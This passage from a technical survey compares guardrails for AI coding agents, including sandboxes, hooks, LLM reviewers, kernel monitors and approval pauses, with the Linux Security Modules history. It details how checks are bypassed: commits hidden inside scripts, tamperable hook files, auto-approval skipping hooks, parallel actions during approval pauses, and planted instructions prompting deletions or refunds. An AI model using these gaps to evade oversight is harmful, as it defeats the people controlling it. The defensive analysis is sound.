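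The reviewer looks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, weaken security permanently or destroy things. It may approve actions of low or medium risk. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy forbids critical ones. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes this approval into account when it assesses the retry, but can refuse again.

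Actions that stay inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer. This limits how much depends on its judgement, but a mistaken approval can still let a harmful action run outside the sandbox.

The published results are mostly about convenience. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that, in its internal deployment, Codex found an acceptable solution after a refusal in more than half of cases. OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and automatically stops the agent after repeated refusals. To measure usability, it checked how often the reviewer accepted requests that users had approved in a sample of internal work from March 2026. This test can reveal needless refusals but provides little evidence about dangerous approvals. To measure safety, OpenAI tested the reviewer on synthetically augmented data, because its ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous cases. The safety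 results therefore depend on how closely the constructed cases resemble real ones.

### How OpenAI runs Codex

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 8 May 2026) describes the company's own settings. Employees can run Codex in the read-only or the workspace sandbox, but the configuration does not let them run it without a sandbox. Auto-review handles requests to go outside the sandbox.

The network policy lets Codex contact expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own domains and Microsoft's login service. It blocks a public text-sharing site and requires approval for any unfamiliar domain. Web searches can use only OpenAI's stored results.

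Another set of rules matches shell commands by their opening words. Some of these rules let employees' agents view code changes on GitHub, or inspect the state of a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers), outside the sandbox and without approval. Others can block particular commands or require approval for them. Administrators distribute the mandatory settings centrally, and employees cannot override them.

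OpenAI also logs prompts, tool results, approval decisions and blocked network requests. Ordinary security software can report that a process started or a file changed, but not why. When that software raises an alert about Codex, a separate AI agent uses the logs to reconstruct what the user asked for and what Codex did. The security team then uses this analysis to decide whether the alert needs further action.

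The account lists no hooks among these controls. OpenAI may still use hooks, but the protections it chose to describe are built in, and its administrators wrote the policy for them. This resembles the LSM arrangement, in which the checkpoint is in the core and the rules come from outside. The account is a vendor's description of its own product, and it gives no figures for how many harmful actions the controls stopped or missed.

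### The sandbox's debt to the kernel

Codex relies on the operating system to enforce its sandbox. It uses Apple's Seatbelt sandbox on a Mac and a separate implementation on Windows. The Linux version has changed, and its history involves LSM.

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex on Linux combined two kernel features. Landlock controlled access to files, and seccomp, which filters the system calls a process may make, blocked the network. Landlock is an LSM module that lets an ordinary program restrict itself and the programs it starts, without an administrator writing a policy for the whole machine. When a command run by Codex tried to write outside the permitted folders, Landlock therefore blocked the write through the kernel's LSM hooks.

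In March 2026 OpenAI changed *codex-linux-sandbox* to use bubblewrap by default and kept Landlock as a legacy option. Bubblewrap is a small program that uses kernel namespaces to give a command its own restricted view of the system. Codex still uses seccomp alongside bubblewrap.

The new sandbox then failed on some Ubuntu Linux computers. OpenAI traced the fault to a profile for AppArmor, another LSM. On the affected machines, Ubuntu's own copy of bubblewrap worked, but the copy that came with Codex could not set up its namespaces. OpenAI changed Codex to use the system's copy when there is one.

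Codex had stopped using an LSM by default, but it still had to comply with the policy of one that Ubuntu had configured. A runtime that relies on the operating system for enforcement has to work within the policies already on the machine. Docker containers can cause a similar problem by blocking kernel operations that the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises customers to use the container as the sandbox and run Codex inside it without a second one.

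### Hooks on Google's hosted agents

An agent used through Google's Gemini API executes code and edits files in a remote sandbox, not on the customer's machine. Google's *Hooks* explains how a customer can add checks by placing a configuration file and any scripts in the sandbox when creating the environment. Google's example hook, like Anthropic's, blocks shell commands that contain "rm -rf".

The protocol is simpler than in Claude Code. One event fires before a tool runs and another after it finishes. The first accepts only "allow" or "deny", with no option to ask the user. After a refusal, the model receives the reason and can try another approach. In one of Google's examples, a hook blocks a file of confidential employee records and suggests a public summary.

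The hook can be a command run inside the sandbox or a request to an outside server. These requests pass through a proxy, which lets them reach only addresses on the customer's list. The proxy can also add the customer's access key to a request as it leaves the sandbox, so the key never has to be in a file the agent might read.

Command hooks have less protection because their files are in the same remote sandbox as the agent. The sandbox separates the agent from the customer's computer but does not by itself protect these files. Google warns that an agent with permission to write files or run shell code may be able to change them. It describes command hooks as guidance and operational guardrails, and recommends loading the configuration from a read-only source if a customer needs strict tamper resistance.

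### Google Cloud's semantic governance policies

Google Cloud also offers a checkpoint outside the agent. A language model judges each proposed tool call against what the user asked for and rules the customer has written in plain language. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 23 November that the feature was in preview, meaning it was not yet in general release.

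The enforcement point is Agent Gateway, which intercepts traffic between an agent and its model. Google Cloud describes the sequence:

1. The agent sends a request to its model, with a token that identifies the agent.
2. The model replies with a proposed tool call, which the gateway intercepts.
3. The gateway looks up the rules for that agent and sends them to the policy engine, together with the proposed call and the conversation.
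4. The judge checks the call against the user's intent and the rules. Both checks must pass.
5. If either fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message that includes a reason, and the gateway passes this to the agent.

The agent's runtime never receives a call that the gateway refuses, but a Claude Code hook depends on the runtime to start it and enforce its decision. The gateway also works with models from several companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, so a customer can apply the same rules to different agents.

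Pogorelec recounts Google's example of a finance agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one policy is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion too, because the user did not ask for it and no policy allows it. An ordinary permission list would not have blocked it, since the agent had permission to delete drafts.

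The judge reads the rules as written each time, and the engine does not translate them into a formal policy language. A compliance department can therefore change a rule without changing any code, but verdicts can vary. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, recommended trying policies in a dry-run mode before enforcing them and using them alongside other controls. The judge also needs the relevant facts, so if a policy depends on the date of an earnings release, the customer should put that date in the agent's instructions.

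Google Cloud presents the judge as an addition to conventional access control. Its *Govern your agents* describes the surrounding parts, including a verifiable identity for each agent and a registry of approved tools and servers. The gateway checks the registry before it allows a connection. These controls can definitively determine who may connect to what, and the judge assesses whether an agent is using a permitted tool appropriately.

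None of this protects a customer who only starts an agent. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* lists six services to enable before anyone can write a policy, and the customer must also set up permissions, networking and the policy engine. Once the engine is running, the check on user intent runs by default, without any written rules.

### What works without any setup

Few controls in these products are always on. Users can switch off Codex's sandbox and bypass Claude Code's prompts, unless an administrator has forbidden it. The second column of the table therefore lists the controls that are on by default.

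| Product | On by default | Optional | What the customer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission prompts before file changes and commands | Auto mode with a classifier; hooks | Permission rules; hook scripts or services |
| Codex on a user's computer | Sandbox with writes limited to the workspace and no network for commands; approval prompts at its boundary | Auto-review; network proxy; permission profiles (beta); hooks | Command rules; lists of domains; hook scripts |
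| Gemini API agents with a remote environment | Separation from the customer's computer | Hooks before and after tools in the sandbox | Hook configuration; scripts or an outside server; list of permitted addresses |
| Google Cloud semantic governance (preview) | Nothing until the customer sets up the gateway and policy engine, then the check on user intent | Dry-run mode; switching off the intent check | Networking and permissions; rules in plain language |

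## Where the checks are placed and what they miss

### Why LSM does not check system calls

Programs reach the Linux kernel through system calls, so a check on each call would cover every route into it. In 2002 such checks were also easy to add, because a module could overwrite entries in the table that links system calls to their code, without changes to the kernel itself. Smalley and colleagues acknowledged the appeal of this approach but rejected it as the basis for a general framework. The checks were subject to races and lacked context, and they could also duplicate work that the kernel was about to do anyway. Some existing modules that worked this way had to reimplement parts of the kernel.

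Placing LSM's hooks at kernel objects, such as files and processes, gives modules better information but makes it harder to verify that the hooks cover every access. Any kernel function may touch a protected object, so a reviewer can't look in one place to confirm that every route to it has a check.

The first version of LSM had gaps that its developers knew about. Socket hooks gave coarse coverage of every network protocol that used sockets, but only three protocol families had more detailed hooks. Coverage of routing tables was limited because consistent hooks would have required invasive code changes. The developers had booted and used kernels with LSM but left systematic testing to others in the project.

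### The 2002 studies of hook placement

Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger at IBM built tools to look for missing checks. They counted 216 hooks in the patch for Linux 2.4.16 (Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, 2002, *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*), slightly more than the 200 places Torvalds had expected. Developers had placed them all by hand.

The researchers wanted to know whether a hook always ran before an operation on a protected object, and whether it was the right hook. One operation may need several hooks. Before deleting a file, for example, the kernel should check that the process may search the directory, write to it and remove entries from it.

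Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, examined the source code without running it. CQUAL is a tool that lets programmers attach extra labels to the types of variables and then finds places where the labels conflict. The analysis worked as follows:

1. A modified compiler and some scripts labelled each local variable that referred to a protected object as "unchecked".
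2. They labelled a function's parameter as "checked" if the function read or changed the object directly.
3. After each hook, they replaced the variable with a new one labelled "checked".
4. CQUAL followed the calls between functions and reported an error wherever an unchecked variable reached a function that required a checked one.

The team applied this to the file system, memory management, networking and communication between processes in Linux 2.4.9. CQUAL reported 524 errors, 431 of them in networking. Most were false alarms, and many came from functions that only counted an object's users or cleared a new object's memory. After the researchers listed these functions as safe, 126 errors still had to be read by a person.

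Some errors arose because the kernel checked one variable and then used a related one. Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit one of these errors in the file-locking code, because the kernel looked up the file again after the check. They sent a patch to the LSM mailing list, and later kernel releases included it. Other errors involved work the kernel starts itself. For example, when a program crashes, the kernel may save the program's memory to a file. The kernel checked the creation of this file but not the later writes, although it would check every write by a user's program. Such an inconsistency is not necessarily a security hole.

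The second study, *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002), recorded what a running kernel did. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang used a modified compiler to add a logging call before each access to a protected object. They also logged system calls and the hooks that ran. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so an exception to the usual pattern was probably a mistake. If two operations changed the same field and only one had gone through a particular hook, they investigated the other.

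They ran benchmarks, a vulnerability scanner, a kernel compilation and their own test programs on Linux 2.4.16. Most of the faults they found arose because the same data could be changed in several ways and the developers had not put a hook on all of them. For instance, the current system call for setting a process's groups had a hook, but an older 16-bit version did not. The kernel also records which process to notify about activity on a file. A hook protected the direct way to change this record, but not two indirect ways. The LSM developers fixed these faults.

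The developers did not fix one anomaly, which the static analysis had also found. The kernel rechecked permission each time a program read a file in the ordinary way, in case the policy had changed since the program opened it, but not when the program had mapped the file into memory and read it there. The developers decided that nobody should map a file that needed the recheck, so policy writers have to follow that rule to make up for the missing check.

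The LSM developers added or revised five hooks because of the two tools. That is few compared with 216 hooks, so it seems reasonable to assume that most were well placed. But the true number of faults was probably higher. One of the main benchmarks ran only about 20% of the kernel's code, and Edwards and colleagues had finished a detailed analysis only for the file system. The static tool covered more code but was known to miss some cases, including those involving global variables.

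The static analysis could examine routes that no test program had taken, and it found the file-locking fault, which ordinary programs would have been unlikely to trigger. The logs made it easier to find out which hooks an operation needed. Jaeger and colleagues wanted kernel developers to use both tools regularly, because a later kernel change could open a route around hooks that had been complete when the developers placed them.

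### A new route into the kernel: io_uring

The kernel gained such a route in 2019 with io_uring, an interface that lets a program place requests in a queue it shares with the kernel. The kernel can carry out these requests without a separate system call for each, so a monitor that watches for particular system calls may miss them. The first LSM hooks written for io_uring arrived only in 2021.

The problem soon returned on a smaller scale. Developers were adding a way for programs to pass commands through io_uring directly to a device driver or another part of the kernel. In March 2022, Moore (2022) pointed out that a security module would receive a command code that could not be interpreted without identifying the driver it was for. The feature then went into the kernel's development tree without a hook.

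Jens Axboe, who wrote its basic framework, agreed in July that the hook should have been there from the beginning. He said he hadn't been thinking much about LSM because nobody he knew used it. Schaufler (2022), in *lsm,io_uring*, answered that more than six billion devices used it, including every Android device. Luis Chamberlain (2022), in *lsm,io_uring*, recalled raising the missing hook as a priority earlier that year, but it was left for later, as often happens in development. He wrote the patch, and it entered Moore's tree on 26 August 2022.

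Schaufler replied that the patch passed the difficulty on to every security module. SELinux, AppArmor, Smack and the rest would need to understand the commands of any subsystem that used the feature, or guess. Chamberlain had the more modest aim of letting modules "at least reject this new file operation". A module can use the hook to block these commands altogether, but it needs detailed knowledge of a driver to allow some and refuse others. The hook closed the gap in coverage but did not fully solve the problem Moore had described in March.

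### The dispute over user namespaces

Also in 2022, kernel developers argued about whether a hook for user namespaces should exist. A user namespace gives a process its own set of user identities, so the process can act as root inside the namespace without being root on the rest of the system. Containers use this feature, and web browsers use it to confine the code of web pages. Attackers use it too, because it lets an ordinary process reach parts of the kernel that normally require privileges.

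*Introduce security_create_user_ns()* (Lawler, 2022) proposed a hook that would run whenever a process tried to create a user namespace. Lawler, who worked at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that some users did not want to block user namespaces for the whole system. The existing options were a system-wide limit, a patch from the Linux distributor, or a kernel built without the feature. Cloudflare had tried to write a more selective policy but had to attach it to the nearest available hook, which was meant for preparing a process's credentials.

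Eric Biederman, who maintained the user namespace code, rejected the proposal several times. On 1 August he wrote that it ["can only break the users of the user namespace"](S19).

 Biederman (2022), in *Introduce security_create_user_ns()*, set out the case at more length on 17 August, after Moore had added the hook to the LSM development tree:

- If a module refuses a namespace to a container or a browser, the program will either stop working or run with less protection.
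- If the program is an attack in progress, an error message lets it carry on and try something else. The kernel should kill it instead.
- Developers may respond by creating namespaces through programs that run with root's privileges, which would make systems less secure.
- The hook is poor for monitoring, because no matching hook runs when a namespace ends and a module has nowhere to store data about it.
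- Modules can already reduce the risk through the existing hook on privilege checks.

Moore replied that several people needed to control and observe the creation of namespaces, and invited Biederman to suggest another way. Biederman thought developers should fix the underlying kernel bugs. Moore sent the hook to Torvalds anyway and described the objections in the request. He argued that the hook affected programs only if an administrator, user or distribution had configured a policy that used it, and that people were already resorting to cruder measures, such as removing namespaces from the kernel. Torvalds (2022) accepted it that October in *Merge tag 'lsm-pr-20221003'*.

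Biederman was right that a refusal can do harm. In June, Biederman (2023) asked Moore how he had dealt with a fault reported in Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, and Moore answered that he did not track Chromium's development. But the harm comes from a policy that refuses too much, and without such a policy the kernel creates namespaces as before. The complaint about monitoring is harder to answer because it concerns the hook itself, which lets a module record when a namespace begins but not when it ends.

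### What a check on tool calls misses

Like system calls, an agent's tool calls form a single boundary that all the model's requests must cross. A check there is easy to add, but it is based only on a description of what the agent is about to do, which may leave out most of the effects.

ActPlane (Zheng et al., June 2026) gives the example of a project that requires the agent to run the tests before committing a change (recording it in the project's history). A hook can search each shell command for "git commit" and refuse the command if the tests have not run. But if the agent earlier wrote a script that includes a commit, the tool call that runs the script contains only the script's name. The hook finds nothing to refuse, and the commit takes place inside a process that the script starts. This can happen even when the agent is not trying to evade the check.

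ActPlane puts the check in the kernel, where it covers every process that descends from the agent. A rule for this example would block any process from running the commit command unless the test command has already succeeded, so the kernel has to keep a record of earlier events. ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network connections and passes them on as data moves between them. When it blocks an action, it returns a message to the agent saying which rule applied and how to comply, such as by running the tests first, whereas an ordinary kernel refusal returns only an error code.

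The team's study of instruction files gives some idea of how many rules need this kind of check. The team sorted the 1,361 policies from 64 projects by what a program would have to examine to enforce them.

| What the check must examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or way of communicating | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use one kind of variable declaration rather than another |
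| One command, file access or network connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

The last three rows make up the 83% of policies that Zheng and colleagues call observable at system level. ActPlane's kernel hooks can enforce only the last two, or 45%, because ActPlane does not inspect file contents. Only a minority of policies require remembering several events, but 81% of the projects have at least one. A language model sorted the policies and people checked a sample of 100 statements, so the exact shares are uncertain.

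Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on a benchmark built from these policies. It resolved between 2.0 and 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included a prompt filter, pattern matching on tool calls and a system that tracked data at the tool level. ActPlane also beat another alternative that enforced rules in the kernel but gave the agent no explanation, so some of its advantage comes from the feedback rather than from where it checks. In a separate test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

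ActPlane slowed agent workloads by 1.9% and kernel compilation by up to 8.4%, but the slowdown may be larger for work that consists mostly of opening and reading files. In tests that did little except access files, Cui, Gu and colleagues (*ContractWarden*, 2026) measured slowdowns of 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical computer. They were comparing a fixed version of ActPlane with their own system. An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to respond, so the first two figures are probably closer to what a user would notice.

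Checks in the kernel can also depend too much on wording, because a rule that names one command does not cover a different program that does the same job. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The kernel can still detect the files and connections the other program uses.

### What the operating system misses

A kernel can record that a process deleted a file, but not whether the user asked for the deletion. One rule in the ActPlane study bars agents from updating a project's dependencies (the outside software it relies on) without approval. The kernel can detect a change to the file that lists them, but any approval would be in the conversation with the user.

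In Google's example of the finance agent, the judge could block the deletion of drafts because it had access to the user's request. An operating system would not be able to distinguish that deletion from one the user wanted. Tools that run on another company's servers are even harder for the operating system to check, because the local kernel handles only the network traffic, which is usually encrypted.

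This lack of context matters most for rules that involve several events, which tool-call checks handle worst. Zheng and colleagues found that 95% of multi-event policies depended on knowledge of the project or the task, compared with 58% of policies about file contents. ActPlane relies on the agent for this knowledge, but an agent that has followed a malicious instruction may write bad rules. Its designers therefore intend the agent's own rules to help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes, and expect only rules from a higher authority to withstand an attack.

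A person could supply the context instead, at least for simple rules about data. ContractWarden, the system Cui and colleagues built, asks for this before a task begins. A model may suggest how the agent should treat each file or folder on a list, but a person makes the final choice from three options:

- "Allow" adds no restriction.
- "Deny" blocks access to the file.
- "No egress" lets the agent read the file but stops any process that has read it from sending data over the network.

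### Watching system calls or kernel objects

ContractWarden enforces these choices with small BPF programs that the kernel runs at LSM hooks, so it monitors kernel objects such as processes and files. Suppose a process reads a customer list marked "no egress" and writes a summary to a new file. The kernel labels the process when it reads the list, and labels the new file when the process writes to it. If a second process reads the summary, it gets the label too, and the kernel blocks it from sending anything over the network.

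A check only on new connections would come too early if a process opened a network connection before reading the customer list. ContractWarden checks again whenever a process sends data. Cui and colleagues say ActPlane fully passed only 9 of the 19 security tests they ran on it, partly because it had no check at this stage. They chose the tests to match ContractWarden's aims, and ActPlane has other features that the tests did not cover.

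ContractWarden passed all 19 tests in each of 30 rounds. It slowed the file-access tests by 12% to 13% in the virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on the physical computer. It protects only the files someone has listed, and does not cover every way processes can communicate. It can also block harmless messages, because it labels a whole process and does not track which of the process's data came from the protected file.

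*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works mainly at the system-call layer. It assumes that an agent will eventually turn malicious and be capable of sophisticated attacks, so it tries to minimize the agent's contact with the host's kernel. The agent runs on a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles most of its system calls in place of the real kernel. BPF programs also intercept system calls so that the policy can respond to what the agent does.

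Lu and colleagues prefer a user-space kernel to a standard container, which shares the host's kernel. They count 37 published vulnerabilities in standard containers over ten years and one in the user-space kernel they chose. These counts depend partly on how many people use each product and look for faults in it.

The LSM developers' objections to system-call checks apply less to a user-space kernel than to a mechanism that intercepts calls from outside. A user-space kernel does much of the requested work itself, so it does not have to predict from a program's arguments what another kernel will do.

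ClawLess can also stop an agent from sending data after it reads a sensitive file. Its published rule blocks the whole agent from writing to outside connections, whereas ContractWarden restricts only the processes and files that the data may have reached. The ClawLess rule has fewer routes to track but may interrupt more legitimate work. ClawLess adds a permission that lets an agent refer to a password or access key without reading it.

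| System | Where it checks | Source of the rules | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | Events in the kernel | Higher authorities before the start; the agent during the task | The kernel and the rules loaded before the start |
| ContractWarden | Kernel objects, through LSM hooks | A person, with suggestions from a model | The kernel, the privileged control program and the person's choices |
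| ClawLess | System calls, through a user-space kernel and BPF | A formal policy that software checks for consistency | The user-space kernel, the monitoring software and the hardware |

All three can catch actions that never appear in a tool call, but none can tell from the action alone whether it serves the user's purpose. Cui and colleagues say that checks inside the runtime have richer information about the agent and can complement a kernel monitor.

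### The order of checks inside the runtime

Even a check on the right tool call may not run. Docker Agent, a runtime from the company that makes Docker containers, has several events before a tool runs, and some of them are conditional. Docker's *Hooks* gives the order:

1. Hooks on the event "tool_input_transform" can rewrite the call's arguments.
2. Hooks on "tool_guard" inspect the rewritten arguments. They can refuse the call or demand the user's approval.
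3. The runtime applies its permission rules and the session's safety mode, which may approve the call automatically.
4. If the safety mode would ask the user, hooks on "pre_tool_use" run and can approve or refuse the call.
5. If the call still needs a decision, hooks on "permission_request" run, and then the user may see a prompt.

The first two events apply to every call. By default, the runtime skips the fourth step if it has already approved the call or if an explicit rule requires asking the user. Docker describes "pre_tool_use" as an approval helper and suggests it for resource-intensive checks that do not have to cover every call, such as asking a language model for a verdict.

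The name "pre_tool_use" is easy to misunderstand. In Claude Code, a hook on the similarly named PreToolUse event can block a call even when the user has turned off permission prompts. A customer who expects the same from Docker Agent may put a safety check on an event that automatic approval skips. Docker's documentation uses "pre_tool_use" to run a script that validates shell commands. With the event's default settings, the script would not check commands that the runtime approves automatically, which no person is watching either.

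In Linux, a request skips a restrictive hook only if the kernel has already refused it, whereas in Docker Agent's fourth step a request can skip the hook because the runtime has approved it. A permissive runtime setting therefore also removes the later check.

Docker has added ways to avoid this. An older option makes a "pre_tool_use" hook run before automatic approval, but Docker recommends "tool_guard" for new mandatory checks. If a guard asks for approval, the user must approve that call, even after choosing "always allow" for the tool. When no user is available, the runtime refuses the call. Guards also cover shell commands embedded in skills, which are packaged instructions for an agent. But guards examine a call only before it runs, so they do not follow the processes that a script starts.

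Docker also moved its default secret-removal hook, which strips secrets from a call's arguments, to the first event so that it works on automatically approved calls. Customers who had set up the older version by hand keep the conditional behaviour until they move the hook themselves. So far, the mandatory events exist only in Docker Agent's native runtime, not in the experimental version that runs on WebAssembly, a portable format for programs.

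## What can change between the check and the action

Even when the right check runs on every call, the thing it approved may change before the program acts. Security engineers call this fault a time-of-check to time-of-use race, or TOCTOU. It has a simple timeline:

1. At the time of check, a program looks at something, such as a file, and decides that an action on it is allowed.
2. At the time of use, the program carries out the action on the assumption that nothing has changed.

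If anything else changes the file between the check and the action, the program may do something nobody approved. A better policy doesn't help, because the decision was correct when the program made it. The usual fixes are to make the check and the action a single operation, or to lock the file until both are finished.

### Wrappers around system calls

In the 1990s and 2000s, developers often added security to an operating system with system call wrappers, which inspect a request before the kernel's own code handles it. For many requests, a program stores details such as a file path in its own memory and passes only their address. The wrapper reads the path from that memory, and the kernel then reads it again. The program can change the path between the two reads, so the kernel may act on a path that the wrapper never checked.

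In 2007 Robert Watson, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, demonstrated that something could intervene during a system call, even on computers with a single processor. Wrapper developers had assumed this was impossible. Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson's summary of the work, names three affected wrapper systems: Systrace (used by OpenBSD and NetBSD), the TIS Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, and CerbNG. Commercial virus scanners that relied on wrappers had the same weakness. The fault also undermined wrappers that only kept records, because the log could show one request while the kernel carried out another.

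Watson had given every affected vendor at least six months' notice, and some many years. Peter Wright (2007), in *Cambridge Researcher Breaks OpenBSD Systrace*, relayed a news report that the developers of Sysjail, which used Systrace to confine programs, had withdrawn their software. Watson concluded that system call wrappers were "a bad idea" and recommended frameworks built into the kernel, including LSM. Watson had designed one of those frameworks, but the attacks demonstrated against wrappers were working code. Watson (2013), in *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility*, still described wrappers as widely used in antivirus products.

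### How kernel frameworks close the gap

LSM avoids reading the program's input twice because its hooks run after the kernel has turned the program's text or file number into the kernel's own internal record. Smalley and colleagues avoided giving hooks pointers into the program's memory. In their directory example, the kernel keeps the parent directory locked until it has created the new directory or the attempt fails, so the lock covers both the module's decision and the action.

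Watson's framework for FreeBSD, another Unix-like operating system, handles a write to a file in much the same way. The kernel locks its record of the file, calls the security modules to check the write, writes the data and releases the lock. It tells the modules who opened the file and who is writing to it now, so a policy can check whether the permission given when the file was opened still applies. The kernel does not pass them the data because, Watson explains, it is still in the program's memory, where a module could not read it without a race. Withholding the data keeps the check reliable, but it also means a policy cannot refuse a write because of what it contains.

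Agent hooks have an advantage here because the runtime has its own copy of the model's arguments. The model cannot change them after a hook has read them, although another hook may rewrite them. The files and scripts that the arguments name can still change after the check.

A checkpoint in the kernel can also be in the wrong place. In the file-locking fault that Zhang and colleagues found in 2002, the kernel looked up a file, called the module to check access to it, and then looked the file up again before applying the lock, so it could lock a different file from the one the module had approved. Such faults are easy to miss when reading code, because a programmer can assign a new object to the same variable after the check. The researchers' method therefore had to look for reassignments after a check and restart the verification from any it found.

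### Agents that act on old information

An agent usually needs several tool calls for a task, and when it makes a later call, it assumes that what it learned from an earlier one is still true. For example, an agent might read a calendar, find that three o'clock is free and book a meeting. The model takes a second or two to interpret the calendar before it sends the booking, and somebody else may take the slot in that time. The same delay becomes a security problem if an attacker can change what the agent has just read.

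Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published the first study of TOCTOU faults in language-model agents, *Mind the Gap*. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed tasks that needed only one tool call and tasks designed to test malicious instructions, which left 66. After reading the sequence of calls for each, they judged 56 to be open to a TOCTOU fault, because a later call relied on something an earlier one had read. They did not measure how often data changes between such calls in real use.

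They tested three defences with GPT-4o, a model that is now old:

- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request to discourage plans that check something first and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring uses a model to list risky pairs of tools in advance, then stops the agent and alerts the user when it is about to complete such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
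- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model does not have to think between the calls. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

The monitor did badly because it used only the tool descriptions, whereas the researchers had also looked at the user's request and the agent's plan. A hook that matches tool names would have the same problem.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, and the paper does not explain the difference. The shorter gap between the check and the action is a clearer result, but the fused tool still makes two calls, and the data can change between them. The service that holds the data can protect it better by accepting an update only if the record has not changed since the agent read it.

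There has been little later work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only one other paper on the subject. That paper found the same race in ten open-source agents that use a web browser, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

### Approval pauses that do not stop everything

An approval prompt should prevent an agent from acting too early, since the action has to wait for a person. In *Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether this holds in six open-source frameworks for building agents. Khan expected four things of them:

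- While a run is paused for approval, none of its consequential actions takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- A run that resumes after a pause does not repeat an action it has already completed.
- After someone cancels a run, or it reaches a time limit, nothing more takes effect.

The frameworks do not formally guarantee all this. LangGraph's documentation says that developers can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which readers could easily take to mean that the whole run stops. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between what the controls appear to do and what they actually do, and leaves it to the frameworks' developers to say which are bugs.

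The tests used small programs without a language model. Each contained one control and an action that wrote a line to a log, so Khan could see whether the action happened too early, too late or twice.

The most serious failure involved agent runs that split into parallel branches, for example when a model issues two tool calls together. If one branch asks for approval, the framework suspends only that branch. An action on the other branch can take effect while the person is still reading the prompt, and a rejection then comes too late to stop it. Khan compares this to a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race inside the framework, with the approval as the check and the parallel action as the use.

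| Framework | Parallel action ran during the approval pause | Action repeated after resuming | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before execution | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the timeout was reported late |
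| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action had the problem with parallel work. Only four of the designs are independent, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI is not one of the five because it asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run.

The other failures varied more between frameworks, so better designs are clearly possible. LangGraph repeats actions because it restarts an interrupted step from the beginning, while three of the other frameworks keep a record of completed work. Most of the cancellation failures in the Python frameworks involved tools that ran on a separate thread and continued after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. OpenAI's SDK avoids one kind of timeout failure because it won't apply its own time limit to a tool it cannot interrupt.

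Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to see which actions took effect despite the pause. All 577 actions that ran alongside the approval request in the same step took effect before the decision. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions in later steps. In LangGraph, an approval therefore holds an action placed directly after it on the same branch, but it is unsafe to assume that it also covers other branches.

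### How often models trigger the problem

To see whether real models would cause such leaks, Khan ran four on three tasks likely to produce parallel calls. The approval request was on one branch of a LangGraph workflow and the consequential action was on another. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action took effect during the pause for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none.

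The action leaked every time a model issued the calls in parallel, which the workflow's layout almost guaranteed. So the 215 runs mainly measure how often these models issued parallel calls on tasks chosen to encourage them.

The models were more orderly on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude called tools on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from another team. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o issued several changes together in 9 of its 52 turns that included an action needing approval, but Claude never did.

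Whether a model issues actions together seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, the model issued both together in all 500 runs. Malicious instructions can also lead models to issue actions together. Khan hid a refund request in a support ticket and ran four models on it 100 times each. They issued the refund alongside other calls in 121 of the 400 runs, and in all 121 the refund went through during the pause. Newer models may well behave differently, but the frameworks would still have nothing to stop a parallel action.

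Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures in the issue trackers of three projects. None described an action running on a parallel branch while a person was deciding, although a person might not notice if this happened.

### A gate outside the framework

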